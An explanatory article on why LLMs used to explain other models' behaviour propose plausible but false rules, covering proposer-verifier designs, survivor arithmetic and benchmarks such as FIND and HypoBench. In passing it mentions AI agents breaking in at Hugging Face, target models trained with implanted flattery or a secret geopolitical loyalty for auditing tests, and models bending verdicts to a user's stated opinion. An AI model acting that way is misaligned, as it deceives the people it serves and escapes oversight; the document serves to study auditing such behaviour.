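# Plausible but false regularities in LLM explanations of model behaviour

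## What is a false regularity, and how does an LLM come to propose one?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often behave in ways that their developers neither programmed nor expected. To study this behaviour, researchers collect a model's responses to many prompts and look for patterns. They now use other LLMs for much of this work. The LLM that describes the pattern is the *explainer*, and the one whose behaviour it describes is the *target model*. The explainer produces a *regularity*, which is a general claim about behaviour, such as "the model apologises when the user complains". A *false regularity* fits the examples given to the explainer but either does not hold for the target model in general or gives the wrong cause.

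Regularities in this sense concern what a model does and which input features make it do so. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats an explanation as a claim about behaviour that an experiment can test, and leaves aside the model's internal computation and training data.

### Why people automate the work

One reason is the amount of text. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR used AI to help and spent roughly $400,000 on model access. Routine evaluations produce less text, but still more than anyone can read closely. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris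 and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates transcript-analysis software on a single evaluation of almost 13 million tokens. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to read a sample by hand and then use automated tools, including LLMs, to look for patterns across the rest.

People also want to find behaviours that nobody thought to test. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a score, can detect only what it was designed to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds that many behavioural tests record a single word, so two models that both answer "Yes" look identical even if one goes on to hedge and the other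 to lecture. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its auditing tool Petri in 2025, saying that the range of possible behaviours is far larger than researchers can test by hand. An explainer doesn't need a list of behaviours drawn up in advance, but that also means nobody has a list of correct answers to check its report against.

### How explainers get their evidence

In the simplest case, a person puts some examples into one prompt and asks the LLM for the pattern. Dubois and colleagues describe the everyday version, in which someone pastes a transcript into a chat window and asks what happened, why the agent failed or what patterns are present. Nothing in this procedure tests the answer. They class it as exploration, which is useful for forming hypotheses but insufficient as evidence.

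A more careful design splits the job between a *proposer*, which writes candidate regularities, and a *verifier*, which tests them. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses this design to compare two collections of text. Its proposer, GPT-3, could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so each prompt held five samples from each collection and an unfinished sentence for GPT-3 to complete, which began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Prompts with different samples produced 60 candidates. The verifier, a second language model, then tried each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, to test how much better than chance the description could distinguish which text came from which collection. The system kept the five candidates that did best on this test.

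Pope and colleagues apply the same split to two versions of one model. Their proposer typically receives 20 pairs of responses. Their verifier is a *judge*, a language model that decides whether a given response shows a given behaviour. It receives new responses, without being told which version wrote them, and scores how well each one matches the proposer's description. In both systems, the proposer writes every rule from a handful of examples. The verifier can reject a bad rule but can't add a good one the proposer missed.

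An *auditing agent* is a language model that questions a target model over many turns in order to report how it behaves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) let their agent write system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), send messages and continue conversations until it has generated 25,000 tokens, then ask it for ten predictions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a smaller agent that compares two models. It has ten turns and can request up to five samples at a time from each model. Karvonen and colleagues' agent starts from an unexpected response and runs 5 to 15 experiments on the prompt that led to it. An agent can follow up a doubtful case, which an explainer with a fixed set of examples cannot do. It also decides which evidence to collect.

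To score such agents, researchers need target models whose behaviour they already know. They therefore use *implanted behaviours*, which they put into a model on purpose by training or instruction. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 target models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty.

### The forms a regularity takes

Many regularities have the form "the model does X when Y", where X is the behaviour and Y is the *trigger*, the feature of the input that causes it. Google DeepMind's instructions require the agent to state both. The team tests the agent on triggers such as a mention of an animal, a spelling error, or a number or digit in the prompt. An explainer may describe the behaviour correctly but name the wrong trigger.

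A comparison between models has the form "model A does X more than model B". Kempf and colleagues study such comparisons under the name model diffing, the search for systematic differences in behaviour between two models. A comparison can be true even if both models rarely do X. It may also include no trigger, which leaves open where the difference appears.

Explanations of particular responses have the form "the model answered X because of Z". In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a target model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline, and the explanation attributes this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt. Explanations of a whole batch of results can also take this form. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigates why OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scores below its GPT-5 Codex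 on a test of work in a computer terminal. Transluce's software compares one model's failed runs with the other's successful runs on the same task.

Each form comes down to a statement about the *behaviour rate*, the share of sampled responses to a prompt, or to a set of prompts, that show the behaviour. A rate is necessary because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce X on one occasion and not on the next. Write r for the rate:

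- "Does X when Y" means that r is higher on prompts with Y than on prompts without Y.
- "A does X more than B" means that r is higher for model A than for model B on the same prompts.
- "X because of Z" means that r would change if someone altered Z and left the rest of the prompt alone.

Few readers distinguish a "when" claim from a "because" claim, although the second is stronger when read strictly. Someone who learns that a model warns users when the topic is medical will assume that the topic causes the warning. An explainer who says the topic "triggers" the warning is claiming that it does.

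### An invented example: the model that warns

In an invented example, a target model adds a warning to 80% of its replies when the prompt contains a number and to 20% otherwise. Nothing else about the prompt affects how often it warns. An explainer receives six prompts with the model's replies. All six prompts are medical questions that mention a dose, such as "Can I take 400 mg of ibuprofen before a run?" Five of the replies carry a warning, and the explainer reports that the model warns on medical questions.

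The report is false, although it fits the examples well and describes something a developer might plausibly have trained a model to do. The model adds a warning only 20% of the time when asked "Can I take ibuprofen with coffee?", a medical question without a number, but 80% of the time when asked "Is the 7:40 train to Leeds direct?", which has a number but nothing to do with medicine. The explainer couldn't tell from the six prompts whether the medical topic or the dose triggered the warning, because every prompt had both.

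Someone who doubts the report can try a *positive test*, a case where the rule predicts "yes", such as another medical question, or a *negative test*, a case where the rule predicts "no", such as the question about the train. The coffee question and the train question are *counterexamples*, inputs on which the regularity predicts the wrong behaviour. A single reply to either would be weak evidence, because the model gives a warning in one in five replies to the coffee question and omits it from one in five replies to the train question. Karvonen and colleagues therefore sample 30 responses to each version of a prompt in their evaluation runs. A judge answers the same yes-or-no question about every response, and the share of yes answers is the behaviour rate.

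Later tests of such rules also use *held-out data* and *counterfactual edits*. Held-out data are prompts and responses that researchers keep from the explainer and use only to test its claims. In a counterfactual edit, researchers change one feature of a prompt to see whether the behaviour changes with it.

### Ways of being false

The warning model can serve to show how reports go wrong.

- A rule can be too broad. "The model adds a warning to most of its replies" is right for prompts with numbers and wrong for all the others. An explainer that has seen only prompts with numbers has no reason to mention them.

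- A rule can be too narrow, as in "the model warns when the prompt gives a dose in milligrams". Prompts with such doses do draw warnings 80% of the time, so the sentence is correct as far as it goes. The error is in the "only" that a reader supplies, because a price or a date would have the same effect. Google DeepMind's scoring treats narrow rules as half right: if the trigger is any mention of an animal and the agent reports a mention of cats, the agent gets half the marks for the trigger.

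- The direction can be wrong. An explainer might report that numbers make warnings rarer or, in a comparison, credit model A with a behaviour that is more common in model B. Kempf and colleagues' judge has a separate verdict for this case, in which the behaviour is present but in the other model. Their LLM-based method assigns the direction by majority, according to which model showed the behaviour in most of the examples behind the rule. When those examples are few, a bare majority can easily point the wrong way.

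- A rule can pick out a side effect of the real trigger, some feature that tends to come along with it. "The model warns on medical questions" is false in this way, because medical questions often contain doses. When Zhong and colleagues graded their 2022 system's descriptions, they had a grade for statements that are highly correlated with the right answer and different in meaning. Their example is "people needs shelter" where the right answer is "there is an earthquake".

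- The pattern can be pure noise. Suppose an explainer receives ten prompts without numbers, two on each of five topics. The probability that both gardening questions draw a warning is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The probability that this happens for at least one of the five topics is about 18%, and the explainer may then report a rule about that topic. Google DeepMind's instructions warn the agent about such accidents. The team also gives the agent two copies of the same model, where any difference it reports is an error. That yields a *false positive rate*, which is how often a method reports an effect or a cause where there is none.

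Side effects of the trigger are harder to deal with than the other faults, because a rule based on one can predict behaviour fairly well. Suppose 70% of users' medical prompts contain a number, compared with 30% of their other prompts. The warning rate is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%, on medical prompts and 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%, or 38%, on other prompts. Warnings are 24 percentage points more common on medical prompts, although the topic has no influence on them. The medical rule is also too broad, because it includes medical questions without numbers, and too narrow, because it leaves out train times.

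*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises the same worry about comparisons of people's writing. If women mention children and family more often than men do when they describe happy moments, that might only be because women mention people of every kind more often.

### True but uninteresting

A regularity can also be true but useless. Zhong and colleagues (2023) call a description valid if it fits more of the texts in one collection than in the other, and they rate its relevance to the user's purpose separately. Suppose a user wants to know how high-scoring essays differ in style from low-scoring ones. The description "achieves higher scores" is valid, because the two groups differ in score by definition, but it is irrelevant to style. Zhong and colleagues also rate a discovery's novelty, meaning how hard it would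 be to come up with, and its significance, meaning how much anyone gains from learning it.

Kempf and colleagues likewise rate how interesting and how abstract a reported difference is, separately from whether it holds on new responses. "Model A produces better responses" is too vague to act on. "Model A uses '|' more often" is too low-level, since a reader would rather know that the model tends to use tables.

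For the warning model, a true but uninteresting claim would be that replies with a warning contain more cautionary language than replies without one. The rule that the model warns on medical questions would matter to a hospital choosing a chatbot, but it is false, because patients who ask about ibuprofen without mentioning a dose would get a warning only one time in five.

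## Why do a few examples support so many wrong rules?

The six prompts in the invented example fit both the explainer's rule about medical questions and the true rule about numbers. They also fit "the model warns when someone asks about taking a drug" and "the model warns when the prompt gives a dose". A handful of examples nearly always fits several rules, and simple arithmetic shows how many to expect.

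### How many false rules survive

Suppose an explainer could consider K false rules, each of which matches the target model on a randomly chosen prompt with probability q. A false rule survives if it matches the model on every example. With n examples, each rule survives with probability qⁿ, so the expected number of surviving false rules is K × qⁿ.

K can easily reach 1,000, because 45 yes-or-no features of a prompt give 45 rules with one feature and another 990 that join two features with "and". If 1,000 false rules do no better than a coin toss (q = 0.5), about 16 of them fit six examples and almost none fit twenty. But false rules often overlap with the true one, which makes q much higher. With q = 0.8, about 262 fit six examples and 12 fit twenty.

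| Examples | Survivors, q = 0.5 | Survivors, q = 0.8 | Survivors, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 262 | 735 |
| 10 | 1 | 107 | 599 |
| 20 | under 0.01 | 12 | 358 |
| 30 | under 0.01 | 1 | 215 |
| 100 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 6 |

An explainer that picked at random from the rules that fit six examples would find the true one about once in 17 tries at q = 0.5, and about once in 263 at q = 0.8. The number of candidate rules, K, matters less than how close they are to being right. If K doubles, the explainer needs one more example at q = 0.5, and about three more at q = 0.8, to keep the same odds.

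The formula assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the prompts the rule is supposed to cover, but the false rules don't have to be independent of each other. Rules about "medicine", "health" and "drugs" tend to survive or fail together, so the survivors come in clusters, but their expected number is the same. The six prompts about doses aren't independent random draws from those prompts, and six hundred more of the same kind wouldn't separate the medical rule from the number rule.

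Randomness in the target model makes the problem worse. The formula rejects a rule after one mismatch, but the true rule in the invented example matches only 80% of replies, so it would survive six examples only 26% of the time. The explainer therefore has to allow some mismatches, as it did when it accepted five warnings out of six. Allowing one mismatch raises the true rule's chance of surviving to 66%, but it also raises the expected number of surviving coin-toss rules from 16 to 109.

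In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had to infer a rule from a few demonstrations in which a grey template guides the completion of a coloured shape. It wrongly inferred that the rule was to delete the most frequent colour. Grey happened to be the most frequent colour in each demonstration, so o3's rule picked out the template every time.

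### Ten examples and a hidden rule

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this arithmetic in *Pando*. They trained copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, each using one to four of ten listed facts, such as a car's price, colour and horsepower. GPT-5.1 received ten random cases with the trained model's answers and was told to write down a rule, be concise and use Occam's razor. GPT-4.1 then applied the written rule to 90 held-out cases.

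The written rules predicted 94% of the held-out answers when the hidden rule used one fact, 84% with two, 65% with three and 57% with four. Guessing would get about half right.

The number of possible rules explains much of the drop. Ten cases can distinguish only about 100 rules that use a single fact, and at q = 0.5 they eliminate nearly all the false ones. With four facts, there are 210 ways to choose the facts and 65,536 ways to assign yes or no to their 16 combinations. That makes almost 14 million rules, without counting different cut-offs for price or horsepower. The researchers excluded lopsided rules, but ten cases would still leave several thousand false ones.

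GPT-5.1 might also have reasoned badly. To check, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues wrote a program that uses no language model. It generates 200,000 candidate rules, discards any that don't fit all ten cases and decides each new case by a vote of the remaining rules. It scored 97%, 87%, 66% and 58%, only slightly better than GPT-5.1, although the researchers had given it the correct form of the rules in advance. Most of the shortfall therefore came from having only ten cases.

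The written rules were often wrong about causes too. For hidden rules that used four facts, GPT-5.1 named only 28% of those facts, and half of the facts it named were not in the rules. In one case, the answer depended on a car's colour, drivetrain and horsepower. GPT-5.1, which in this run also had some data from inside the trained model, reported that the answer was yes for white cars with front-wheel drive. Its rule left out horsepower and was right on 75% of held-out cases. The car's year had no influence on the answer, yet "2004 or earlier" matched eight of the ten cases, as many as the best rule based on horsepower alone.

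More examples help only if the explainer can find the rule that fits them. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models examples of arithmetic with an altered rule and asked them to work out the alteration. The rules they proposed usually reproduced the examples but seldom matched the true alteration, and they matched it less often as the number of examples grew. Most models did better when given only the rule than when given only 512 examples.

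### What six examples without an exception allow

Nobody knows K or q for a real explainer, but another calculation needs neither. Suppose the explanation is that a model always warns on medical questions, and the model warns on all six medical questions chosen at random. If it fails to warn on a fraction p of medical questions, the chance of six warnings in six is (1 − p)⁶, which falls to 5% when p is about 39%. So at 95% confidence, the model might still fail to warn on as many as 39% of medical questions.

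For larger samples, a useful shortcut is that the exception rate may be as high as 3/n after n examples without an exception. This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. With 20 examples the shortcut gives 15%, close to the exact 14%, and with 100 examples both give 3%. With six examples the shortcut gives 50%, which is too high. Claiming that fewer than 1% of prompts are exceptions requires about 300 examples without one.

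The bound applies only to the kind of prompt sampled. Testing a model on three hundred questions about painkillers gives little evidence of how it answers questions about vaccines.

### Differences that come from noise

Comparing two models can produce a rule even when the models don't differ. Two identical copies of a model, A and B, might each end half of their replies with a question. If someone samples five replies from each, the chance that all five of A's replies and none of B's end with a question is one in 1,024. The reverse is equally likely, so the probability of a 5–0 split in either direction is about 0.002.

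An explainer that reads ten replies can notice length, tone, lists, apologies, jokes and many other traits. If it looks at 100 independent traits, each of which appears half the time, it can expect 0.2 5–0 splits by chance, and it will find at least one in 18% of comparisons. If it accepts any lead of at least three replies, such as 4–1, it can expect 11 false differences. Traits that appear half the time are the worst case; a trait that appears in 10% of replies would produce a 5–0 split only about once in 85,000 comparisons.

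If Google DeepMind's agent used a new prompt in each of ten turns, took five samples per model and looked for 100 such traits each time, it would find about two 5–0 splits on average, even between identical models. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they test more hypotheses, but an LLM that reports only the most striking contrast doesn't usually list the traits it passed over.

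### FIND: functions with known answers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) was an early large test of whether language models could find and describe a hidden rule by experimenting. It contains more than 2,000 functions, which are rules that turn an input into an output. Some transform numbers or strings of letters. Others score how closely a word relates to a topic, such as road transport, or map one fact to another, such as a country to its capital. Some functions have a deliberate exception, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined".

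The explainer was an agent that could run the function on inputs it chose, see the outputs and repeat this until it was ready to write a description. For number and fact functions, it was told that part of the input range might behave differently and that it should describe any such part. It was also asked for a simple description that "explains most of the function behavior", which a rule without the exception would satisfy.

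Schwettmann and colleagues scored the agent in two ways. For functions involving numbers and strings, the agent wrote code as well as a description, and they compared the code's outputs with the function's. For those involving strings, topics and facts, another language model read the agent's description and chose which of three examples came from the function, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

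| Type of function | Scoring method | GPT-4 agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 33% |
| Strings | Code | 23% |
| Strings | Choice of three examples | 82% |
| Topics | Choice of three examples | 56% |
| Facts | Choice of three examples | 78% |

The string results depend heavily on the scoring. The agent worked on the same functions in both rows, but a vague or slightly wrong description can be enough to pick the right example out of three, whereas the code has to reproduce the output exactly.

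The 78% score for facts is too high for a similar reason. The agents almost always missed the exception, describing "capitals except in South America" much as they described "capitals". Only two of the ten test questions for such a function came from the exceptional region, and functions with exceptions even scored slightly higher than those without. Agents that question language models can similarly name a behaviour but miss its trigger.

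Schwettmann and colleagues suspect that the agents tried too few inputs to find the exceptions, and a simple calculation supports this. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so an agent that tries six countries at random has a 68% chance of missing all 12. With 20 countries the chance is still 26%, and the agent would need to try 42 to bring it below 5%.

The agent's choice of inputs also hurt it when it had to identify a topic. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". These all score close to zero whether the hidden topic is spiders, chess or lighthouses. Nearly every narrow false rule fits such examples, so they eliminate almost nothing. When the researchers gave the GPT-4 agent ten starting words, two of them related to the topic, its success rate rose from 56% to 89%.

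An agent can report a wrong rule even when it has enough data. In one run, the GPT-4 agent tested a number function at every whole number from −50 to 50. As the input rose, the output stayed near 9.7, fell steeply between inputs of about 5 and 8, and then stayed near 0.7. The agent reported that the fall occurred between −6 and 0.

### What has changed since FIND

GPT-4 is several generations old, and later models have done better at some versions of the task. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 96 hidden systems, including ciphers, circuits and game opponents. Each model could experiment for a fixed number of turns and then had to predict outputs for new inputs or, in the games, beat the opponent. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, with more than 70% accuracy on most easy systems and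 about 40% on most hard ones. According to Yin and colleagues, the common weakness was planning, because the models didn't efficiently adapt their experiments to what they had learned. These scores aren't comparable with FIND's, because a model can predict well without being able to state the rule.

In 2025, models still inferred general rules better than exceptions. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could infer the rules of modified chess, card and dice games from play. Most scored above 90% on the ordinary rules and far lower on the hidden special ones. On one special rule in chess, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while comparable models trained to reason at length scored below 25%. The extra reasoning may have introduced wrong assumptions that the models then built on.

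Asking directly for the exception doesn't remove the problem. *ABD* (2026) gave eleven frontier models a default rule and cases that broke it, and asked for a logical formula that picks out the exceptions. GPT-5.4's formulas fit best, but they were very large and generalised weakly to held-out cases. This is expected from the survivor calculation, since far more rules can fit the same cases by luck when formulas are long.

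Agents now also do more to test their conclusions. FIND's agent stopped once it had written a description. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) explains image-recognition models, then generates new images to test its explanation. If the model's scores don't match the prediction, the agent starts another round of experiments. In one run, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings, but revised this after pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest. Further rounds improved the results across 130 models with known faults. Testing remains a weak point elsewhere. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), which covers models' internal parts, strong models usually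 formed reasonable hypotheses but often failed to test them properly.

By late 2026, an LLM could find most planted flaws in at least one setting. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) gave an LLM query access to models trained on data from a large stroke trial, some with a planted flaw. The LLM found the flaw in 96% of blinded runs and almost always listed it first. But it also listed about ten problems per run on the flawed models, and more on models with no planted flaw. Most of the reported problems failed a check the researchers had fixed in advance, though the check suited the reports poorly, so the true share of false ones is uncertain.

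## Why do explainers settle on the most obvious or familiar cause?

When several rules fit the same examples, the explainer's choice among them depends on its prior expectations. An LLM has learned from its training text what chatbots tend to do and why people behave as they do, so it produces some explanations much more readily than others.

Statisticians call such an expectation a *prior*, meaning how probable a rule seems before any evidence arrives. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change it:

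odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under rule A ÷ probability of the evidence under rule B)

Suppose the explainer of the warning model initially assigns the medical rule 20 times the probability of the number rule, because developers often train chatbots to be careful about medicine. All six of its prompts were medical and contained a number, so the chance of a warning is 80% each time under either rule. The fraction in brackets is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 20 to 1.

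The coffee question would change the odds. A reply to it has an 80% chance of containing no warning if the number rule is right, and a 20% chance if the medical rule is right. Each reply without a warning therefore divides the odds in favour of the medical rule by four, and three of them turn 20 to 1 in favour into about 3 to 1 against. An occasional warning would push the odds back up, but on average five replies to this question would be enough to correct even such a strong expectation.

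### When the familiar guess is right, and when it isn't

Familiar explanations are often correct. Karvonen and colleagues took four odd behaviours whose causes other researchers had already published. In one, a model's reasoning reached the right answer, but the model kept stating a wrong one because it had memorised that answer in training. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked each model ten times per behaviour for the five most likely causes. The published cause came first in 57 of the 80 lists and among the first three in 74.

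There are only four cases, all of which someone had managed to explain. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always find an approximately correct cause within 10 to 100 guesses, but this is little help to a person who reads only the first guess.

The researchers' own investigations include cases where the first guess is wrong. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to pick two television shows from a list of 14, and it included *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies. In its written reasoning, the model attributed this choice to the show's fame. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

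In another case, a streamer's fame misled an explainer. Google's model Gemma, working with tools for the streaming site Twitch, looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. An LLM with access to descriptions of Gemma's internal state concluded that Gemma had chosen a famous streamer, but Gemma had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool.

### Blaming the user's opinion

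Karvonen and colleagues also measured how often an explainer blames an obvious cause that made no difference. They used posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, they collected ten verdicts from a target model with a user's opinion added, such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole", and ten without it. They kept a post only if at least six of the ten verdicts given with the opinion agreed with the opinion.

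For each target model, they assembled 150 positive cases, in which the user's opinion raised the share of agreeing verdicts by at least 50 percentage points, and 150 negative cases, in which it changed the share by no more than 15 points. With ten replies per version, 15 points allows a difference of at most one reply. The verdict shown to the explainer agreed with the user in all 300 cases, so agreement didn't distinguish positive cases from negative ones. The explainer had to judge whether the story alone would have led to the same verdict.

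The explainer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the prompt and one reply, then answered an open question about why the target model had reached that verdict. A judge checked whether each explanation explicitly attributed the verdict to the user's opinion. Every explanation did, including those for all 150 negative cases for each of the two target models.

A second test used multiple-choice exam questions with a planted cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer B or a check mark beside one option. Opus 4.8 attributed the answer to the cue in 43% of the negative cases for Qwen3-8B and 36% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. These rates might be higher on harder questions, because the target's answer was more likely to be correct in the negative cases, which gave Opus 4.8 another good explanation for it.

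The same model wrongly blamed the cue much less often when the researchers asked a yes/no question about whether removing the cue would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. The table shows Opus 4.8's false positive rate and its true positive rate, the share of positive cases in which it blamed the cue.

| Cue | Target model | "Why?": false positives | "Why?": true positives | Yes/no: false positives | Yes/no: true positives |
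|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's opinion | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 12% | 67% |
| User's opinion | Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 100% | 3% | 32% |
| Exam cue | Qwen3-8B | 43% | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| Exam cue | Qwen3.5-397B | 36% | 91% | 3% | 62% |

With the yes/no question, Opus 4.8 now missed many real effects. For the larger target, it missed 68% of the cases in which the user's opinion had mattered. On exam cues for that target, its overall accuracy was about 78% with the open question and 80% with the yes/no question, so the new wording mostly made it attribute answers to the cue less often. On opinions, the yes/no question brought a real gain. It raised accuracy to 78% for the smaller target and 65% for the larger, whereas an explainer that always gives the same answer is right only half the time.

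The wording probably matters because asking "why?" assumes there is a cause, and these short prompts contained one obvious candidate. Asking about removing that candidate makes the explainer consider the prompt without it. The open test was also somewhat harsh, since an explanation that named both the story and the opinion as causes would presumably count as blaming the opinion.

Someone who reads that the model agreed because of the user's opinion will expect a different verdict without that opinion. In the negative cases this expectation is wrong, even if the opinion was a cause. The story and the opinion may both have favoured the same verdict, and either might have been enough to produce it.

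Outside the experiment, positive and negative cases won't come in equal numbers. If exam cues mattered in one case in ten, Opus 4.8's rates imply that explanations giving the cue as the cause would be right about one time in five. Explanations giving the user's opinion as the cause would be right one time in ten.

The target models did the opposite when they explained themselves. Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 1% of cases, whether or not the opinion had mattered, and the larger model never did. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on thousands of explanations from their investigations. The trained Qwen3-8B cited the opinion in 84% of cases where it had mattered and 82% of cases where it had not, so it had learned to name the cause but not when the cause applied. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, with rates of 61% and 31%.

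### Causes that stand out by repetition or timing

A feature can also stand out because it appears often. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 26 statements about one invented community and 13 about another. The same share of each set described good behaviour. When asked to choose a teammate, the models picked someone from the less-described community 15% of the time on average, compared with 46% for human participants.

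Preferring the better-documented group can be reasonable, because a longer good record is slightly stronger evidence. But three of the four models in a follow-up test, including GPT-5.2, still favoured that group when its record was slightly worse, in both a social and a financial version of the task. When both groups had equally long records, most choices were close to even.

The models also inferred causes from suggestive timing. Mai and colleagues described pairs of events that might or might not be connected, such as a surge of emails before a promotion decision, and asked people and models to rate the connection from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning uncertain. People averaged 4.3 and the models 5.4. GPT-5.2 gave 6.2, not far below the 7.0 it gave when the description included direct evidence of a connection. It could use contrary evidence, since its rating fell to 2.6 when the supposed effect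 came first, but it treated a plausible story as nearly proved. An explainer could make the same error when an unusual reply follows an unusual phrase.

### Rules that contradict expectations

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs could recover known rules from written examples. In one task, the examples describe college applicants, and the simplest rule is that students with an A in maths get in. The score combines the share of relevant features that the model finds with how accurately it describes their effects. A model can score well even if it also proposes several false rules, because the score doesn't penalise them.

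On the simplest tasks, the best of the four models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, recovered 93.8% of the rules. When the outcome depended on interactions among more than two features, the best score was 38.8%. Distractors, details that appear in the examples but don't affect the outcome, reduced the DeepSeek model's score to 38.3%, and random errors in the outcomes reduced it to 40.0%.

More false rules fit the evidence in harder tasks, so these falls alone don't show how much the models' expectations contribute. Liu and colleagues therefore inverted the college rules, so that an F in maths got a student admitted. Three of the four models recovered the inverted rules when they were simple. On the more complex versions, the average score was below 15%, and one model scored zero when there were many distractors. The models could overcome their expectations when the evidence was clear, but they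 did badly when the rule was both strange and hard to see.

Without seeing any examples, the models recovered more than half of the simplest rules for college admission and shoe sales, but less than 20% of those for voting and personality. Some of their apparent success at inferring rules from data on the first two tasks may therefore be good guessing.

These models are now old, but newer ones show the same conflict in biology. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave AI agents 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. Agents built on Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li then altered the data to support a different answer, for instance by swapping two genes. The agents followed the altered data in only 61% of runs, and in 30% they kept the original answer.

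To test whether poor analysis was the cause, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed the altered data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could read the evidence, but they often didn't act on it when the gene names were familiar.

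Distrusting data that contradict a textbook, as a biologist might, doesn't seem to fully explain why runs kept the old answer. Most of those runs never mentioned a conflict, and even when the changes to the data looked biologically ordinary, the answer changed in only 67% of runs. In a separate test, the researchers deleted the gene that marks a certain type of cell. One agent noticed that the gene was missing and still chose it as "the only option left".

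Expectations can also affect which result an agent reports after it has done the analysis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) assigned beliefs to data-analysis agents, which then tended to select final analyses that agreed with those beliefs.

LLMs can also give their prior beliefs too little weight. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes an LLM that strongly believed a hypothesis and then received 25 facts supporting it and 25 against it. A formal Bayesian calculation preserved much of the belief, giving a probability of 0.74, but the LLM's own estimate fell to 0.51, as if it had held no belief beforehand. Those facts bore directly on the hypothesis, whereas an explainer usually has to work out what its examples support, which may leave more room for its expectations to influence the explanation.

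### One cause or two together

Some expectations concern the form of a rule. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts a test from child psychology in which certain objects turn on a machine. Under an OR rule, any one of these objects is enough, while under an AND rule, all of them must be on the machine together. The LLM places objects on the machine, observes what happens, and then has to identify the rule and which objects turn the machine on.

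Models of several families and sizes reliably found OR rules and struggled with AND rules, even when the evidence for the AND rule was equally strong or stronger. Human adults show a similar bias, and the models answered more like adults than like children. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned this bias from their training data.

A model explainer with this bias would list two separate triggers when the behaviour needs both together. In one such case, Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma misstated the range of a computer function in 87% of replies when the function's two parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 7% to 17% when they renamed just one of the two.

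The gap was narrower for the strongest model in a later test. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used four objects, two of which worked the machine, and counted an attempt as successful only if it identified both those objects and the rule.

| Participant | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
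| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 4% | 46% |
| Human adults | 67% | 94% |

Each model had only 24 attempts per rule, so small differences mean little. Preference also doesn't explain the whole gap, because AND rules take more work to establish. A participant learns a lot from seeing one object turn the machine on by itself, but if two objects turn it on together, the cause could be either one or the combination, and the participant needs further tests to find out.

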